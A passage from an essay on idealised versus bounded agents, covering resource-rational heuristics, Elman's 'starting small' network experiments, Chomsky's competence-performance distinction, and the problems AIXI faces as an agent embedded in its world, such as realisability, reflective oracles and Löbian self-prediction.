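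A bigger difficulty is the assumption that people can draw samples with the right probabilities. A few samples take little computation only if each one does. The host with conditions on his guest list would already have solved his puzzle if he could draw one acceptable list at random, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly in every case.

### Costs that would fit any behaviour

Both explanations depend on how long thinking takes, which brings back the problem that researchers can adjust the assumed time until behaviour looks optimal. With the pay-offs in the table, imagining one case is best if acting takes less than 9 times as long as imagining a case. Imagining three cases is best if acting takes between 9 and 25 times as long, and five if it takes between 25 and 49 times as long. A researcher who sees someone imagine three cases can therefore always call this optimal by assuming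 that each case took, say, a fifteenth of the time needed to act.

An independent test has to fix the cost before looking at the behaviour that the cost is meant to explain. For instance, a researcher could measure how long people take to imagine a case in one task and use that time to predict how many cases they imagine in another. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes a machine-learning method for deriving the best heuristic for any decision environment. If researchers also set the cost of each piece of information, they can compare the heuristic with the steps people take, which is a more demanding test than matching a single number.

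The bus experiments meet part of this standard, because the researchers set the penalties for time and error. But the prediction that people take more care when mistakes are penalised more heavily is weak, because a theory that people are merely sensible would also predict it. Lieder and colleagues report that quantitative comparisons with rival models also favoured theirs. The objection therefore counts mainly against the claim that people make the best use of their resources. It does little to support the unlimited agent as a description of people, because that agent would not respond at all to a penalty for time.

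### Whether a small memory helps a learner

So far, limits have explained why people need certain abilities. In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) made the stronger claim that a limit can help a learner succeed. He trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network has to remember that the subject is "boys", although "dogs" comes between the subject and the verb.

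The network failed when he trained it on the full language from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and added complex ones in stages. It also succeeded on the full language when he restricted its memory at first. He began by wiping its record of earlier words after every third or fourth word, then lengthened this interval in three stages, and finally stopped wiping it. The first stage took 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the final performance was as good.

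Elman argued that a short memory hides complicated sentences, so the network can first learn from short fragments what nouns, verbs and plurals are, then use that knowledge when its memory grows. He did not think starting small always helps. For example, a network learning the rule "one or the other but not both" needs to see every combination early. If the case where both are present comes late, the network learns "one or the other or both" and usually cannot correct itself.

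Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, found no need to start small. According to *Connectionnist simulations*, a review of a later book on such networks, they could not replicate Elman's findings and got better results by starting with the full complexity. They returned to the question in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999). Elman had repeated his result several times with different networks and settings, so one unlucky run probably does not explain the disagreement. Still, because the replication failed, his simulation is weak evidence that children benefit from a poor memory.

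Even if Elman was right that a small memory helped his network learn, it would not help an unlimited learner. His network needed help because it kept no record of old examples and could change its hypothesis only gradually. A learner that remembered every example and compared every grammar would have neither problem. One limitation helps here only because another is present, which resembles the economists' theory of the second best.

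### Sentences that nobody can follow

The best case for leaving limits out comes from linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of it when her memory is short or her attention wanders. His theory of grammar described competence and left the limits to a theory of performance.

The sentence "The letter the clerk lost arrived" is easy to understand, but most people lose track of "The letter the clerk the manager hired lost arrived." Both come from a single rule, which lets a speaker follow a noun with a clause that describes it. To exclude the longer sentence, a linguist would have to add a limit on how many times speakers may use the rule.

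There are good reasons not to add a limit on nested clauses to a grammar. "The letter the clerk the manager hired lost arrived" is hard to follow, but "The manager hired the clerk who lost the letter that arrived" has just as many clauses and is easy, so the trouble seems to come from holding unfinished clauses in mind. A reader with a pencil can also work out the difficult sentence by pairing "manager" with "hired", "clerk" with "lost" and "letter" with "arrived", so she knows the rule well enough to apply it to sentences she can't follow in her head.

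The assumption that listeners have unlimited memory passes the relaxation test. We can imagine a series of listeners who can keep track of one unfinished clause, then two, then three, each agreeing with the one before about every sentence both can handle. The assumption also passes the survival test, because every sentence is finite and so needs only finite memory, just as any computation that ends needs only a finite stretch of Turing's tape. Whether it passes the target test depends on what linguists want to explain. A theory of which sentences are grammatical and what they mean can assume unlimited memory, but a theory of why listeners lose track of a sentence must include memory limits.

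Critics doubt that the two theories should be separate, and *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds*, a thesis on neural-network models of language, argues against the distinction. Its simulated networks learned complex nested patterns with finite resources and performed comparably to people. If one limited mechanism can explain which sentences people follow and which they don't, a separate unlimited grammar may seem unnecessary. The distinction can also protect a grammar from evidence, because a linguist can blame memory whenever speakers reject a sentence that the grammar allows. As with the effort of thinking, the remedy is to measure the memory limit independently and check that it predicts which other sentences are hard.

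Neural networks are a serious rival to Chomsky's idealisation as an account of what listeners do. But a network that fails on the same sentences as people would not by itself explain why a reader who works through such a sentence on paper arrives at one particular meaning. Chomsky's idealisation can explain this because removing the memory limit leaves the grammatical rule unchanged, and real speakers use that rule. In contrast, if we removed the limits on a person solving a Rubik's cube, she would no longer need the method she actually uses.

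## Whether a model may place the agent outside its world

Chomsky could remove the memory limit from his model of a speaker without changing the grammar. Removing the computation limit from a general learner requires a second false assumption, that the agent is outside its world. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, but no program can produce AIXI, so none of those environments can contain it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison of the agent to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him.

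### Why the agent has to be bigger than its world

Suppose a program prints 0s and 1s, and a predictor guesses each digit before it appears. Solomonoff's method of prediction, which AIXI extends to action, makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence a program can print. Now suppose a computer could carry out this method exactly.

1. Someone could write a contrarian program that runs the method, waits for its guess and prints the other digit.
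2. The contrarian is an ordinary program, so the method should make only a limited number of mistakes about its output.
3. But the method gets every digit wrong.

This is a contradiction, so no computer can carry out the method exactly. Choosing AIXI's actions is even harder than making its predictions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that AIXI therefore does not consider any environment that contains another AIXI.

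The same gap appears between finite machines. If a predictor takes 1,000 steps per digit, a contrarian that runs it might take 1,010. A predictor that can learn the output of every program with up to 1,010 steps per digit must therefore take more than 1,000 steps per digit. Making the predictor faster doesn't help, because a contrarian that runs it and takes slightly longer can still defeat it. A Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*), but people are less powerful than theirs.

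### When the truth is not on the list

Realisability is the assumption that the true environment is among those the agent considers. It holds for AIXI in any computable world, but not in a world that contains other agents as powerful as AIXI.

A coin example shows what can happen when the assumption fails. Suppose the coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 10 per cent or 60 per cent. It initially thinks they are equally likely. If four of the first ten tosses are heads, the odds in favour of 60 per cent are about ten to one. After 100 tosses with 40 heads, they are about ten billion to one. The agent is practically certain that heads is more likely than tails, when the opposite is true. If someone offers it even bets of $1, it bets on heads every time, expecting to win an average of 20 cents a toss, but loses an average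 of 20 cents instead. More computing power would not help, because the agent's calculations are already correct.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the guarantee that remains. If a hypothesis has a starting weight of w, the agent gives whatever it sees at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gave it. The coin agent therefore gives the whole run of tosses at least half the probability that the 60 per cent hypothesis gave it. This guarantee is of little use when both hypotheses are bad.

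Demski and Garrabrant also warn that the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40 per cent or 60 per cent of the time, and it starts out thinking them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Whenever heads are ten ahead, the agent is 98 per cent sure of the 60 per cent hypothesis, and whenever tails are ten ahead, it is 98 per cent sure of the other. With a fair coin, both situations keep recurring for ever. Demski and Garrabrant say nobody knows how well AIXI would do in a world it cannot represent, because the existing proofs that it acts well assume realisability.

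A longer list of hypotheses would have solved the coin agent's problem, but in some worlds no list would be enough. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and deliberately build a different route. Because the map affects where the road goes, no map can be accurate.

Greco's term for a manageable problem, "small world", comes from Savage, who warned in 1954 that his theory of decision suited only such problems. In his example, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can easily list the possibilities and see what each action would lead to. Savage thought it ridiculous to plan a whole life this way, by choosing one policy now for everything that might happen. AIXI can choose such a policy only because its list contains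 every computable possibility, and even that list is incomplete if the world contains AIXI.

### Damage that the agent cannot foresee

An agent modelled as outside its world cannot represent damage to its own hardware. Theorists call this the anvil problem, after a machine that might drop an anvil on its own head. AIXI could watch anvils crush ten computers and learn that anvils crush computers, but nothing in its model identifies its own reasoning with what happens inside the computer it runs on.

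The mistake can greatly reduce the agent's reward even if the agent has a perfect model of everything outside itself. Suppose a robot can earn 1 point a day for 100 days by pressing the better of two buttons. It can take a shortcut through an X-ray room for an immediate bonus of 5 points, but the X-rays would scramble its circuits and make it press buttons at random. It will earn 100 points if it avoids the room and about 55 on average if it takes the shortcut. AIXI's formula gives the shortcut a value of 105 points because it assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step. AIXI could consider a program in which the buttons stop working properly after the shortcut, but that program would represent the damage as a fault in the world, not in AIXI's own reasoning.

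Orseau and Ring removed the separation in two stages. Their space-embedded agent keeps its program and memory inside the environment, which can rewrite both, but a separate device with unlimited computing power still runs the program. No agent of this kind can do as well as every other agent in every environment, because for any given agent there is an environment that detects its program, never rewards it and always rewards all others.

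In the second stage, the environment also does the agent's computing. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and one pattern inside it serves as its heart. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, may destroy the heart if they hit it. If the agent scores a point for every step that its heart survives, the best agent is the starting square whose heart is expected to last longest. That agent may have to learn to avoid gliders. The anvil problem disappears, because an anvil would be another pattern on the same grid.

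However, someone still has to choose the best starting square from outside, using a model of the whole universe. Orseau and Ring admit that they have very little insight into what that model should be. Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer, which no agent inside the world can consult. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the definition seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Their criticism seems fair, because the equation specifies which agent would be best without explaining how any agent copes with its situation.

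### Opponents as capable as oneself

Agents outside their world also have trouble predicting one another. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some probability to the other players' actual plans. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's beliefs meet this condition and every player acts optimally on them, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing plan alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of plans that includes the best replies of players who consider that same set.

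In a small example from Leike and colleagues, the game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and every plan on the list has the player cooperate until a certain round, or until the other defects, and then defect for ever. One plan never defects first. If Ann believes that Bob has one of these plans, her best reply is to cooperate until she thinks he is about to defect, and then to defect for ever. That reply is also on the list. But if tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added, the list no longer always contains the best reply. After a defection, it may now be worth cooperating again in case the other player is willing to forgive, and no plan on the old list does this.

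Adding the missing reply may not help. Meulemans and colleagues explain that Bob's best reply may change once he considers Ann's new plan. Ann then has to add his new reply to her list, which may change her best reply, and so on. The list has to contain every plan that results from considering the list itself.

Reflective oracles provide such a list. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer in general. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than p?", where the program may itself query the oracle. A program can therefore query whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program prints 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. The oracle instead answers yes or no at random, with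 equal probability. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so neither answer counts as wrong.

An AIXI that considers every program with access to the oracle is itself such a program, so its list includes agents as powerful as itself. Leike and colleagues also proved that a computer can approximate one such oracle ever more closely, although nobody can tell when a given answer has become accurate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), an expanded version of their paper, says that the original did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly.

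An agent that can predict its equals may still play badly against them if it does not know the game. Suppose one player wins when two pennies match and the other wins when they differ. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. The second could do much better by changing its play, but with a dogmatic prior it can believe that any change would end its rewards for ever. Leike and colleagues avoid this by making the agents explore. Each agent repeatedly samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

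Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They think its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power. They therefore do not know how it would treat self-improvement, which matters most to an agent that is short of time.

### Predicting one's own actions

An agent inside its world can make predictions about itself, and these can mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that may take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about how much money each choice would bring. If it proves that taking the $5 would bring more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

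An agent that chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs about what each choice yields will take the $5 if it searches long enough. Let P be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. With a shorter search, it would have missed the proof and taken the $10.

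Probabilities do not remove the difficulty. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any result given that it does is 0 divided by 0. It could allow a small chance of acting unexpectedly, but it might then draw the wrong conclusions about what would follow. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Because a damaged agent does many foolish things, it expects going right to be disastrous, so it keeps going left.

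The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Like AIXI, it is harder to compute than the programs it considers, so its own behaviour is not among them. They studied a very simple environment that immediately returns each 0 or 1 the agent sends. A person would soon notice the pattern, but there is a sequence of actions for which joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next digit will come back unchanged.

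The trouble comes partly from programs that stop printing, which leave the predicted probabilities adding up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the agent learn any environment that involves no chance. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether rescaling also works for environments that involve chance. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that mislead it, since their proof lets an adversary choose them.

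Meulemans and colleagues combined joint prediction with a new oracle. Their agent considers whole universes, each a program that produces both the agent's actions and what it perceives. The oracle supplies the agent's predictions, which average over these programs, and the programs may query the same oracle. The agent's own behaviour is therefore once again among the hypotheses it considers.

Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about others. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other player runs the same program and so will make the same choice. Otherwise, it expects the other to cooperate half the time. If the agent cooperates, there is a 90 per cent chance that the other does too, and it expects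 2.7 points. If it defects, that chance is 10 per cent, and it expects 1.4. It therefore cooperates, whereas an agent that treated the other's choice as independent of its own would defect.

The calculation follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice does not affect the other player's. Placing the agent inside the world does not settle this dispute, so the cooperation also depends on the decision theory. Evidential reasoning also makes the cosmic-ray problem worse. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent can hold beliefs under which any departure from its policy is evidence that it lives in a bad universe, so it never departs and never finds out otherwise.

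They acknowledge several idealisations. No computer can run their agents. The agents must also all consult the same oracle, which makes their predictions about one another consistent before they meet. With this oracle, they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. How an agent could safely change its own decision-making is still an open question. Any practical version would probably lack a grain of truth, and nobody knows whether its performance would then decline gradually or collapse.

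### Adding ignorance to an unlimited agent

Some of AIXI's idealisations can be relaxed separately. Reflective oracles place the agent in a world with equally powerful agents, but its computation remains unlimited. Bounded optimality limits the agent's computation but leaves it outside its world. Neither approach makes the agent's knowledge insufficient in Wang's sense. Reflective AIXI can predict equally powerful agents only because the oracle lets its hypothesis class include them, which restores realisability.

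An agent with unlimited computing power can still lack knowledge. The coin agent would lack the hypothesis it needs however much computing power it had, and joint AIXI cannot represent its own behaviour. Knowledge can therefore be short when computing power is not, which counts against Wang's view that the two shortages are aspects of one problem. But these agents cannot cope with their ignorance, because Bayes' rule only shifts confidence between hypotheses they already have. After a thousand tosses, a person would notice that neither 10 nor 60 per cent fits the coin and would think of a third possibility, which the coin agent cannot do.

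An agent with unlimited computation would gain little from being allowed to add hypotheses when its existing ones do badly. It could have considered all of the new ones from the start, except those it could not consider later either, such as hypotheses about agents as powerful as itself. Wang is right here that the model has to be rebuilt, because the ability we want to explain, learning to think of new possibilities, is useful mainly to an agent that cannot hold them all at once.

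Demski and Garrabrant partly agree. They do not mind that nobody could run AIXI, since a theorist may study an impractical program to understand something it shares with practical ones. They object that agents inside their world must solve several problems that differ in kind from the one AIXI solves. Yet they investigate some of these problems with agents that have enormous computing power, like the one that searches for proofs about the $5 note. That agent runs into trouble because it reasons about itself, and limiting its computation would hide the trouble without explaining it.

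Wang's system, NARS, has no complete list of possibilities, so a user can tell it about a kind of coin it has never considered. But it also lacks the guarantees that realisability provides.
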